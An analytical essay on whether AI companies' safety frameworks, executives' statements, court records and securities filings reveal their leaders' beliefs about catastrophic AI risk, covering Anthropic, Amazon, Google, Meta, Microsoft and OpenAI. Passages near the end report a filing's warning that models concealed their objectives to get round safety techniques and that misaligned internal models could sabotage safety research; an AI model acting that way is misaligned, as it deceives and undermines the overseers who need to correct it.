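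This is what we would expect if Karnofsky's argument is right. Under the old policy, a similar finding would have required a pause or slowdown. After Anthropic removed that requirement, it announced the finding based on a forecast. But the models had also improved a great deal since February, and a company selling shares has other reasons to announce such a finding. Investors can sue if a prospectus leaves out a risk, and they may like the news that AI is speeding up the company's research.

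On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). By then the company had no close equivalent of its old pledge to pause, and in August it had said that no pause would be necessary. This pause is narrower than the one it once promised, because it covers general release and not development. Karnofsky had written in February that he did not believe any leading company would pause or slow down significantly on the basis of this sort of policy. OpenAI's slowdown of Astra in August counts against that view because its framework required the slowdown, but Anthropic's pause does not, because its policy did not require one.

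### Was the old promise ever binding?

Critics of version 3.0 objected more to how Anthropic had presented the old policy than to the new one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz lists commitments that the company abandoned, including a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous, and asks how far it had broken its word. Some critics recalled Anthropic employees assuring them privately that the policy bound the company. In a remark quoted in an online discussion of Mowshowitz's piece, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. He asked people to recognise that he had been right to call it empty, and one commenter asked where he had said so in advance.

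Defenders reply that the policy always had an escape clause. Williams and Freund traced the clause's history, which only partly supports this defence. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. Ordinary competition would not have qualified. In October 2024 the company added a footnote that broadened the clause to cover any developer about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate.

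Anthropic's 2023 pledge was therefore nearly unconditional, while the version it dropped in 2026 already depended on what competitors did. A reader who had relied on the headline promise since 2023 would have missed the larger of the two changes. Karnofsky conceded that people could easily have got the impression of a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that a pause would have been a more credible warning than a worrying report. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. But they had never expected Anthropic to pause. If it had kept the pledge and used the escape clause, it would have had an incentive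 to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. On balance they preferred honesty about the constraints to a promise that the company wouldn't keep. They praised the new reports for covering models that Anthropic uses only internally, but warned that the company would still be "grading its own homework".

They also argued that if competition was the real obstacle, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. In June, Anthropic proposed a federal agency with the authority to act on test results, which partly addresses this criticism.

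### Why commitment is a poor gauge of belief

Anthropic weakened its commitment without lowering its stated concern. Version 3.0 still described existential threats and recommended security against state hackers, and it added a new category for sabotage by AI systems. Readers can't tell whether Anthropic's leaders were privately as worried as before, but readers can explain the weaker commitment without assuming that the leaders changed their minds.

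The value of a promise to pause depends on how much danger a pause would remove, which is a separate question from how much danger there is. Here are three executives with invented views:

| | Chance of catastrophe | Share of it that a pause would remove | Reduction from a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried, with no close rivals | 10% | One half | 5 percentage points |
| Worried, with close rivals | 10% | One fiftieth | 0.2 points |
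| Fairly unworried, with no close rivals | 1% | One half | 0.5 points |

The executive in the last row thinks a catastrophe is only a tenth as likely as the executive in the middle row does, but has more reason to promise a pause. If Anthropic's leaders moved from the first row to the second between 2023 and 2026, they would have dropped the pledge without becoming any less worried about a catastrophe.

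That is Anthropic's own account, so it deserves some suspicion. The company's revenue also grew enormously over the same period, which made a pause more expensive. An executive who had become more attached to the revenue could have given the same explanation. The November pause is some evidence against this interpretation, though security incidents and a planned share sale may also have motivated it.

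### Does the voluntary document have motives of its own?

No law required Anthropic to write the Responsible Scaling Policy, but the company designed it to influence other people, so it isn't simply a record of private beliefs. Anthropic hoped that competitors would copy the policy and that legislators would build on it, and both did. Karnofsky described one of the original goals as creating a "testbed" for practices that could later become regulation. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, still connects Anthropic's voluntary practices with regulation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for AI legislation and then lists the voluntary actions that Anthropic has taken towards them. A company that wants certain laws has a reason to describe the dangers that would justify them.

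The policy is also a management tool. Karnofsky credits it with getting many departments to cooperate on filters against biological weapons, and he thinks the filters would otherwise have been much weaker. He now prefers goals that are ambitious but achievable. A goal chosen because staff can reach it shows what the company thinks is feasible, but very little about how much danger would remain once they reach it.

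The law also partly covers the voluntary document, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk isn't limited to the compliance framework. Lawyers may have suggested separating the two documents, since this keeps ambitious promises out of the one that the state can enforce. Karnofsky was already pressing for a looser policy when Anthropic created the compliance framework. Whatever the intention, the company was able to drop the pause commitment from a text that it had designated as voluntary.

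### Companies with a single document

Anthropic included loss of control in both documents but harmful manipulation only in its compliance text. This suggests that when another signatory adds harmful manipulation to its framework after the EU code, the addition is weak evidence of what its executives believe. The comparison gives no such reason to discount loss of control.

Other companies often weaken their promises too. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of companies' frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' own accounts failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. The exact percentages are uncertain because a Claude model did the first round of coding and no human other than Zhu checked it independently. But if most revisions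 weaken something at companies whose leaders probably hold quite different views, a weakened promise is little evidence of whether a company's leaders worry about catastrophic risk.

Karnofsky's argument about incentives should apply to any company that attaches a burdensome consequence to a threshold, however many documents it has, but his explanation of Anthropic's motives may not apply elsewhere. He thought a company that cared little about reducing risk, and made its promise to look good, would simply abandon the promise once it became hard to keep. A company that feared the risk but had close rivals could publish the same revision. Anthropic's readers at least have a long account from the person who led the rewrite, including what he disliked about the old policy and what he thought Anthropic's leaders expected. When a company publishes one framework and no such account, readers have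 only the revision.

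## Do executives' own words agree with their companies' frameworks?

Executives' statements mostly agree with their companies' frameworks when both address the same risk. Executives who dismiss AI catastrophe tend to mean a machine takeover, which their companies' frameworks often leave out. Those who fear a catastrophe usually say so more bluntly in interviews than their companies do in writing. Interviews have the advantage of a named speaker, but executives choose their words for an audience there too.

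### The 2023 statement on extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement whose signers agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The signers below come from the Future of Life Institute's record of leaders' statements and, for Microsoft, from the journalist Garrison Lovely's article *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (Lovely, 2024).

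| Company | Leaders who signed | Did the chief executive sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah | Yes |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, Wojciech Zaremba, board member Adam D'Angelo | Yes |
| Google | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Lila Ibrahim, all of Google DeepMind | No (Sundar Pichai) |
| Microsoft | Kevin Scott, chief technology officer | No (Satya Nadella) |
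| xAI | Co-founders Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu | No (Elon Musk) |
| Meta | None known | No (Mark Zuckerberg) |
| Amazon | None known | No (Andy Jassy) |

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all signed the statement of concern about AI risk, and their companies then published the first three frameworks, before the Seoul commitments. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, whose heads did not sign, published theirs afterwards. The three early companies also had some of the most advanced models, which gave them a practical reason to go first.

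A missing signature is weak evidence that someone is unconcerned. Musk called AI humanity's biggest existential threat in 2014, and in 2024 he gave a 10–20% chance that it "goes bad". A signature also reveals little about how likely the signer thinks extinction is, since someone who put the risk at 1% could reasonably call it a global priority.

### What Amazon wrote

For its 2023 summit on AI safety, the British government asked companies under what conditions they would consider it unsafe to continue. Amazon, which did not yet have a framework, replied in its *AI Safety Summit* submission that measuring the abilities of frontier models was "an evolving science" and that it evaluated its Titan models with risk-based approaches.

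The *Frontier Model Safety Framework* of 2025 is much more definite. Amazon presents it as consistent with its endorsement of the Seoul commitments, and thanks METR for feedback on the draft. Besides the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it sets one for cyberattacks and one for automated research. A model reaches the cyberattack threshold if it enables a moderately skilled attacker, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. It reaches the automated-research threshold if it can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of models that pose severe risks. Amazon first says that automated research could also help solve global challenges, then gives better weapons and better hacking as examples of the risks.

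Amazon defines its thresholds as abilities that could cause significant harm "if misused". It has no threshold for a model that acts against its developers.

If an Amazon model crosses a threshold, the testing team reports to the senior vice president in charge of the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leadership then approves the safeguards and decides whether to release the model. The framework doesn't name the chief executive at any of these steps. Amazon does tell the OECD, in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission, that it uses its own framework to classify the risks of its Nova models.

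Amazon also promised to revisit the framework at least once a year. Any version it writes to satisfy SB 53 will be weaker evidence of its leaders' beliefs than the 2025 text, which it wrote to meet a voluntary commitment.

### What Amazon's leaders say

Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and chairman, said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord that subjugates or kills everyone was "overhyped". In December 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI tools were much more likely to help and even save humanity than to destroy it. He was still calling AI a force for good in June 2026, according to *‘AI is going to create a labour shortage’* (Collins, 2026).

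Andy Jassy, the chief executive, has said less about catastrophe. Williams (2024), in *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy says AI is both the biggest risk*, reported his view that AI was both the biggest business risk and the biggest opportunity facing companies that year. Jassy made a similar point in October 2026, warning that established companies could lose their competitiveness within three to five years if they used AI only for small improvements. His April 2024 letter to shareholders promised benefits that would "astound us all" and, as Lovely points out, did not mention extinction.

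Amazon joined the argument over slowing AI development only in September 2026, through a spokesperson. Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026) quoted the company as rejecting the idea that progress and safety are alternatives. Amazon said developers should release models when they are ready and safe, but it did not call for a slowdown.

Jassy was more direct on a podcast the following month. According to a Chinese account of the interview, 虎嗅网's *亚马逊CEO 深度访谈* (2026), he suggested focusing on cybersecurity as the most urgent threat rather than fixating on more outlandish scenarios in which AI destroys humanity. He reasoned that models can find many software flaws that people have missed, so a company will be defenceless unless AI agents can repair its code within minutes. Jassy has a stake in which risk people worry about, because Amazon sells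 the computing power that such agents run on, so his ranking may be less credible.

In November Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, published a blog post on AI safety. *Amazon’s AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches, is path to AI* (Bensinger, 2026) reported his warning that "hype" about the subject can distract leaders from building better software. Garman compared a kill switch to a car's emergency brake, which nobody relies on as the main protection. He wanted developers to monitor their models continuously and to give an AI agent no more permissions than the person operating it. He also wrote that "trust isn't built by making promises about our intentions", which is in tension with Amazon's framework because the framework rests on a promise not to release dangerous models.

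### Why Amazon's words and text differ

Amazon's leaders have spoken publicly about three of the relevant risks, and their remarks on these overlap with the framework more than they conflict with it.

| Risk | Framework of 2025 | Leaders' remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Threshold | Jassy calls cybersecurity the most urgent threat |
| Automated AI development | Threshold for full automation | Jassy celebrates AI-assisted engineering: six people rebuilt a core system in 76 days, a job that once took forty people a year |
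| AI that acts against its developers | No threshold | Bezos and Jassy play down takeover; Garman wants strict limits on agents |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from treating catastrophic risk as a single risk. An executive who finds a machine takeover far-fetched can approve a hacking threshold without contradiction. Garman goes further than his company's framework by asking for controls that work regardless of the model's goals. Well-publicised breaches by AI agents in 2026 probably explain his request better than a long-held private fear does.

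Amazon wrote its framework in response to outside pressure from the Seoul commitments, and its three thresholds closely match the threats that METR found most often in such policies. Because Amazon had examples to copy, its threshold for automated research is weaker evidence of anyone's beliefs than the same threshold in the first three frameworks.

Commercial interest could explain the calm tone. Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, and Jassy said that its computing capacity for the year had sold out. 李 (2026), in *亚马逊首次公开回应AI安全争论*, put Amazon's investment in Anthropic so far at $13 billion, with up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets commercial targets, while Anthropic has promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud within ten years. Amazon's executives would have reason to sound reassuring even if they were worried, so their tone is weak evidence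 that they are not.

They may also see catastrophe as mainly other companies' problem. Amazon develops its own models, but according to IT之家's *亚马逊：AI模型必须经过严格测试，确认足够安全才能发布* (2026), observers don't usually consider its models direct rivals to the strongest ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and the leading Chinese companies.

The one hint that Jassy voiced a concern in private is the headline of The Information's *Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown*. If he was worried about hacking, he later said much the same in public. A worry about losing control of the model would mean that his private and public positions differed, but it wouldn't come from Amazon's framework, which has no threshold for that risk.

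### Microsoft, Google and Meta

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a February 2023 interview that runaway AI would be "a real problem", and that the answer was to start with uses where humans are unquestionably in charge. Four months later he told *WIRED* that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Microsoft's framework tracks advanced autonomy, including automated AI research, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. This is compatible with both remarks, because the framework sets out what to do if a model becomes dangerously autonomous, while Nadella was talking about whether to worry that highly capable AI would arrive. The concern could also have come from others at Microsoft, such as its chief technology officer, who had signed the extinction statement.

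The Future of Life Institute found that leaders at Google DeepMind regularly discuss extreme risks and those at its parent company don't. In August 2026 Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind told Fortune (2026) that it would "be irresponsible of us not to talk about existential risk". Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out". But in an April 2023 television interview he had named humanity losing control of the technology as the downside. The broadcaster's voice-over presented this as a remark about disinformation and fake images, so it is unclear what he meant. Google DeepMind's framework covers loss of control in its section on misalignment. Hassabis and Legg express that worry openly, so the section can be explained without assuming that Pichai privately shares it.

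Of the executives, Mark Zuckerberg has views that most closely match his company's framework. In April 2024 he said that nothing the field was working on in the next year was "in the ballpark" of existential risks. He called deception by AI systems a longer-term, theoretical problem but thought concern about biological weapons made a lot of sense. METR found in December 2025 that Meta's framework includes biological weapons but omits loss of control. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026. According to 李, the heads of Meta and Nvidia held that each company should assess and control its own risks. That position fits Meta's promise to stop developing a model whose critical risk it can't reduce, because Meta alone decides when the promise applies.

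### Are the warnings sincere?

All this assumes that executives who express alarm mean it, which many critics doubt. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI executives draw attention to speculative future harms so that present ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes, seem small. He contrasts them with tobacco companies, which fought regulation by asking for more evidence of harm. He points out that in March 2023 Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models and then didn't observe it. That September, the president of the European Commission repeated the wording of the extinction statement and, moments later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States.

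This shows that talk of extinction may have helped the industry, but not that executives raised it for that reason. Musk's and Altman's warnings date from 2014 and 2015, years before the European Commission proposed its AI Act. Executives who wanted every company to stop, but thought stopping alone would achieve nothing, would also have signed the moratorium letter and carried on.

Other sceptics suspect nearly the opposite motive. Yann LeCun, while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, promoted the idea that AI leaders spread fear to gain influence over regulators and secure rules that suit them. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Their opposition fits the theory that companies use distant risks to avoid regulation better than the theory that they want regulation to hold back competitors.

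In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport imagines Ford publishing a glossy report that warns its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames and adds that nothing can be done while less cautious carmakers exist. He calls the AI equivalent "doom trolling". He argues that if companies believe their warnings, the only moral response is to stop and try to make others stop, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich shareholders.

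Newport's argument is about what companies ought to do. It can't show what their leaders believe, because people often continue with work they think is dangerous. One of his readers gave the example of fossil fuel companies in the 1970s, which knew the risks of their product and kept selling it. An executive may also expect the technology to arrive anyway and think that careful developers improve the odds. Or an executive may believe in the danger and not mind it. According to several accounts that Lovely cites, the Google co-founder Larry Page thinks AI could kill everyone and has dismissed efforts to prevent this as "speciesist".

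Lovely offers the main evidence against the marketing theory. If fear of extinction served large technology companies, their chief executives should be spreading it. In late 2024 nine of the ten most valuable companies in the world were technology firms, but Musk was the only one of their current leaders who said explicitly that AI posed an existential risk. The others mostly promised great benefits and manageable risks. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm.

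Lovely's evidence counts strongly against an industry-wide conspiracy, but it is weaker evidence that the start-ups were sincere, because their incentives differ from Amazon's or Meta's. A young company raising money for a single product may gain from describing it as powerful enough to be dangerous, while a cloud provider with millions of cautious business customers probably wouldn't.

The marketing theory is harder to reconcile with how the warnings changed as the start-ups grew. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023 he was saying he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and his September 2024 essay on the future of AI mentioned only disruption to jobs as a downside. Amodei published a long essay about AI's benefits in October 2024, partly to counter his reputation as a pessimist. Lovely attributes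 the change to investors, lawyers and regulators, though he accepts that the two men's views may have shifted. He also quotes an employee of a leading AI company who had discussed the subject privately with many of the people involved and thought their concern was usually genuine.

Since then the trend has reversed. In September 2026 Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, and leaders at OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported him. Altman said that progress should still be rapid, but slower than it could be. OpenAI and Anthropic were larger than ever, so the reversal doesn't fit the theory that companies simply become quieter as they grow. More capable models and a summer of security incidents had given leaders new reasons both to be alarmed and to look responsible. Expressing alarm was also politically risky, because President Trump was calling concerns about AI safety a hoax.

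### A resignation in September 2026

An episode from the same month could support both sides of this dispute. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned with a post that accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". It drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that many people saw his post as either a terrible blunder or calculated fear marketing, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

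If the post was a blunder, it is fairly good evidence of Hubinger's view, because he said what he thought against his employer's interests, but if it was marketing, it reveals almost nothing about what he believes. The content fits a blunder better. A claim that AI is powerful enough to kill everyone might impress an investor, but an admission that the company doesn't know how to control it is unlikely to help sell shares. Anthropic's share sale in November still set a record, but that shows only that the warning didn't ruin the sale.

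Hubinger leads a research team rather than the company, so it is unclear which of his colleagues share the view he attributes to "we". Amodei has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", but that could include outcomes short of extinction. Axios adds that people inside an AI company can use a figure such as 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, so neither number is necessarily a careful estimate.

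Anthropic's own documents contain nothing so stark. Its August 2026 Risk Report argued that a catastrophe caused by its models' own goals was unlikely. This doesn't contradict Hubinger, because the report assessed existing models and he was talking about a decade in which he expects far stronger ones. But the report alone doesn't show how worried some senior staff are about the future.

### Could a framework expose a worry that an executive hides?

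When an executive sounds calm in an interview but the company's framework is alarming, the framework doesn't necessarily reveal what the executive really thinks, partly because both are public. An executive who wanted to hide a fear from investors would be unlikely to let the company publish it on its website after lawyers had checked it.

An invented example shows how rarely the inference would succeed. Suppose that 30 of 100 chief executives are privately worried about an AI catastrophe and 70 are not. Half of the worried ones and 90% of the unworried ones speak calmly in public, which leaves 15 worried and 63 unworried people who sound calm. So about 19% of the calm executives are hiding a worry. Now suppose that, because of outside commitments, 95% of companies with worried leaders and 90% of the others publish a framework:

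hidden worry: 15 × 0.95 = 14.25

no worry: 63 × 0.90 = 56.7

About 20% of the calm executives whose companies have a framework are hiding a worry. Reading the framework raises that estimate by less than one percentage point. For a hidden worry to be more likely than not, companies with unworried leaders would have to publish a framework less than 23% of the time (63 × 0.23 ≈ 14.25). That rate was plausible in 2023, when hardly any company had a framework, but the Seoul commitments made it implausible.

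The inference would therefore need a passage that takes seriously the same risk the executive plays down, and that no rule or outside commitment prompted. The executive would also have to be its likely source, which is doubtful if a colleague openly holds the same worry or if specialists wrote the text and the company adopted it as a group. None of the chief executives of the companies in the table is known to have personally shaped the relevant passage.

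| Company | Did its first framework precede the Seoul commitments? | Does it cover the risk its chief executive plays down? | Does a colleague voice the worry openly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | No | No | None known |
| Microsoft | No | Partly, as advanced autonomy | Yes, Kevin Scott |
| Google | Yes, by a few days | Yes, as misalignment | Yes, Demis Hassabis and others |
| Meta | No | No | None known |
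| OpenAI in 2025 | Yes | Partly, as AI self-improvement | Yes, Wojciech Zaremba |

OpenAI in 2025 comes closest to a conflict between a company's framework and its chief executive's words. Its first framework preceded the Seoul commitments, and in the April 2025 version the company predicted that its systems would soon be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm. In an essay the same year, Altman wrote that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable". The two statements are compatible, because severe harm in the framework starts at thousands of deaths or injuries, which a person could expect a resilient society to survive. The best reason to suspect that Altman was more afraid than he said in 2025 comes from outside the framework, in the fear he expressed in 2015, before he had a company to protect.

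## Which records show private beliefs better?

In at least two industries, oil and tobacco, outsiders eventually read companies' internal documents and could compare them with executives' public statements. AI companies have released very few such documents, so readers have to rely on court exhibits, investor filings, lobbying, spending, delayed model releases and the accounts of former employees. Some of these are barely better than a safety framework at showing whether an executive fears a catastrophe.

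### What oil and tobacco companies knew

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) tested how well the company's scientists had understood climate change. It used 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 peer-reviewed publications. Twelve of these documents, seven of them internal memos, contained a total of 16 projections detailed enough to test. The company's own scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the 16, usually with academic colleagues.

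A projection can miss because the climate model is wrong or because people burn more or less fuel than the modellers assumed. Supran and colleagues therefore scored each projection in two ways. One compared the projected warming per decade with the warming that followed. The other corrected for emissions by asking how much warming each projection implied for a doubling of carbon dioxide:

implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

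Forcing is the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, measured in watts per square metre. It is 3.7 when carbon dioxide doubles. A projection counted as accurate if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between it and observations included zero. Ten of the sixteen projections met this test for warming per decade, and twelve did after the correction.

They also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its error with the error of a forecast of no warming. For example, if the no-warming forecast missed by 0.50°C and the company's missed by 0.15°C, the score would be 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 70%. The sixteen projections averaged 67%, and those from the company's own models averaged 72%. Academic and government models of the period averaged 69%.

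Lee Raymond, Exxon's chief executive, said in 1999 that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, called the models "not competent" in 2013. A 1988 internal memo had set out a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions". Yet the projections by Exxon's own scientists were about as uncertain as those by outside academics (±21% for Exxon, ±16% for the academics), and they ruled out the possibility that humans were causing no warming.

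This is strong evidence of what the company's scientists thought, but weaker evidence of what its executives thought. An Exxon scientist briefed the management committee in 1977, and the company circulated a 1982 projection widely among managers, so executives had plainly heard the forecast, though Raymond could still have disbelieved his own staff. Two of the three authors have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic.

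Tobacco companies left blunter records. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote in an internal memo that the company was in the business of selling nicotine, "an addictive drug". In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told a congressional committee under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive. Leaks, lawsuits and the 1998 settlements later made millions of pages of company documents public.

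Even here, the memo and the testimony came from different people, 31 years apart. Yeaman's memo shows what the company's senior lawyer thought in 1963 and makes it hard to accept that his successors had never considered the question. It doesn't prove that any of the seven executives lied about his own belief, and prosecutors who investigated them for perjury charged none of them.

### Can software find cheap talk?

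When private records are unavailable, researchers can look for vague commitments in public ones. Leippold, Bingler and colleagues (2022), in *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives*, trained a language model on climate texts and used it to classify the climate commitments in 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020 as precise or imprecise. The reports came from companies in the MSCI World index, which covers large firms in rich countries. The researchers treated a high proportion of imprecise commitments as a sign of cheap talk.

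The published version of the study, *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives* (Bingler, Kraus and colleagues, 2024), found less cheap talk only at companies that had faced targeted engagement, in which investors press a particular firm about its plans. Companies that had joined voluntary disclosure schemes produced more of it. An earlier paper by Bingler, Kraus and Leippold concluded that firms' support for one such scheme, the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, was mostly cheap talk, and that these firms reported mainly the climate risks that mattered least to their business.

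These correlations don't show that joining voluntary schemes makes companies' plans vaguer. Companies with vague plans may join because the schemes require little. But the pattern matters for frameworks because the Seoul commitments were also voluntary, which makes signing them weak evidence of serious intent.

The method itself would work poorly on AI safety frameworks. Because SB 53 penalises broken promises, a worried executive with a cautious lawyer might publish only vague ones. A researcher who used software to count vague sentences would then mistake the lawyer's caution for the executive's indifference. Climate researchers can also compare a company's words with its measured emissions, but nobody has an equivalent measurement for catastrophic AI risk.

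### Where the comparison with AI fails

Oil and tobacco companies denied dangers that their own staff had described, whereas several AI companies warn of danger publicly. A leaked memo in which an Anthropic scientist warned of catastrophe would not be surprising, because Anthropic's staff already say such things in public under their own names. It would be surprising if Anthropic's leaders privately put the risk at a hundredth of the figure they give in interviews. The chief executives of Amazon and Meta play down the danger of losing control of AI, so those companies could still follow the oil and tobacco pattern of being more alarmed in private than in public.

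Supran and colleagues could also check Exxon's projections against the warming that had since occurred. An executive's estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe can't be checked that way while no catastrophe has occurred. Private forecasts of AI capabilities would be easier to check. A company that told regulators a capability was ten years away, while its planning documents assumed two, would be in a similar position to Exxon.

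### Messages and testimony from lawsuits

The largest collection of private messages about AI risk has come from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded. Musk sued in 2024, accusing the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission, and both sides have published old emails.

On 25 May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that his answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He seems to have seen the technology as dangerous and a pause as futile, which is what defenders of frontier companies now argue in public. When he wrote the email, he didn't have an AI product to advertise or an AI regulator to reassure.

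But Altman wanted something from Musk, a possible backer who was already known for his warnings about AI. An ambitious founder who privately thought the danger was exaggerated might have written much the same email.

An email from January 2016 is harder to dismiss. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, told Musk and others that the company should become less open as it came closer to building AI, because publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous to build an unsafe system. He thought it was "totally OK to not share the science", and that openness was useful in the meantime for recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". Sutskever was explaining to colleagues why the company's public image would not last, and he had little reason to invent a fear to do that. The email is therefore good evidence that he took the danger seriously in 2016, but not evidence of what the current leadership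 believes, since he left in 2024.

OpenAI published that exchange itself, because it suggested that Musk had accepted secrecy long before he complained of it. Each side in a lawsuit chooses the excerpts that help its case, so the excerpts don't show how often an executive expressed a view. Suppose two executives each write 10,000 messages about AI over ten years. The worried one expresses alarm in 2% of them, or 200 messages. The unworried one does so in 0.1%, or 10 messages, perhaps while thinking aloud or trying to recruit someone who is nervous about AI. A lawyer who wants ten alarming quotations for a complaint can find them in either set of messages. Someone who read only the complaint could not tell the two executives apart, though anyone who read all the messages easily could.

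Executives also know that a court may read their messages. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats as evidence for an antitrust case. People who expect disclosure write less down or write with a court in mind. A company's messages from before it had many lawyers are therefore likely to be more candid than its recent ones.

Witnesses can be punished for lying under oath, but they don't have to volunteer what they believe. When Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's 2015 warning about superhuman AI. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind and asked what his biggest nightmare was, and Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, told the senators that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear. When Blumenthal let him respond, Altman said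 he feared the industry could cause significant harm to the world.

None of his answers was false, as far as anyone can tell. A senator who had asked him for a probability of human extinction would have learned more, or at least made him refuse to answer. Lawyers in a civil case rarely have a reason to ask for one. When Sutskever gave a deposition in Musk's case in October 2025, lawyers asked him about matters such as a 52-page memo in which he had accused Altman of a pattern of lying. The memo is evidence about how far to trust Altman's other statements, but not about how likely either man thinks a catastrophe is.

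### What companies tell investors

Unlike frameworks, securities filings have identifiable people responsible for them. In the United States, the chief executive, the finance chief and most of the board must sign the registration statement for a share sale. Investors can sue any of them if it contains a material falsehood or leaves out something material.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages describe risks. Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said people hold this concern even "within our organization".

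Several of the warnings Nolan quotes are more specific than this. Anthropic disclosed that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". Nolan also quotes warnings that misaligned models used inside the company could undermine its safety research or the training of later models, and that a catastrophe could be so large that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover it.

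None of this shows much about what Anthropic's executives believe, because the law makes it cheap to warn and risky to stay silent. Suppose that investors could recover $10 billion if a serious AI incident happened and the company had not warned them. An executive who put the chance of such an incident at 0.1% would still expect silence to cost

0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million.

A company gives up almost nothing by including a paragraph of warning. An executive who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% would include the same paragraph as one with a different estimate, so readers can hardly tell from it which estimate an executive holds.

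By October, Anthropic also had little choice but to state the danger of AI plainly in its filing. The previous month Evan Hubinger, one of its research leads, had published his warning about human extinction. The State of AI pointed out that if the company underplayed the danger, a current employee would be on record contradicting its filing. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* had already guessed at the wording in a mock risk factor, which offered no guarantee that the products "will not precipitate the collapse of civilization". The real passage may reflect Hubinger's post more than the chief executive's beliefs.

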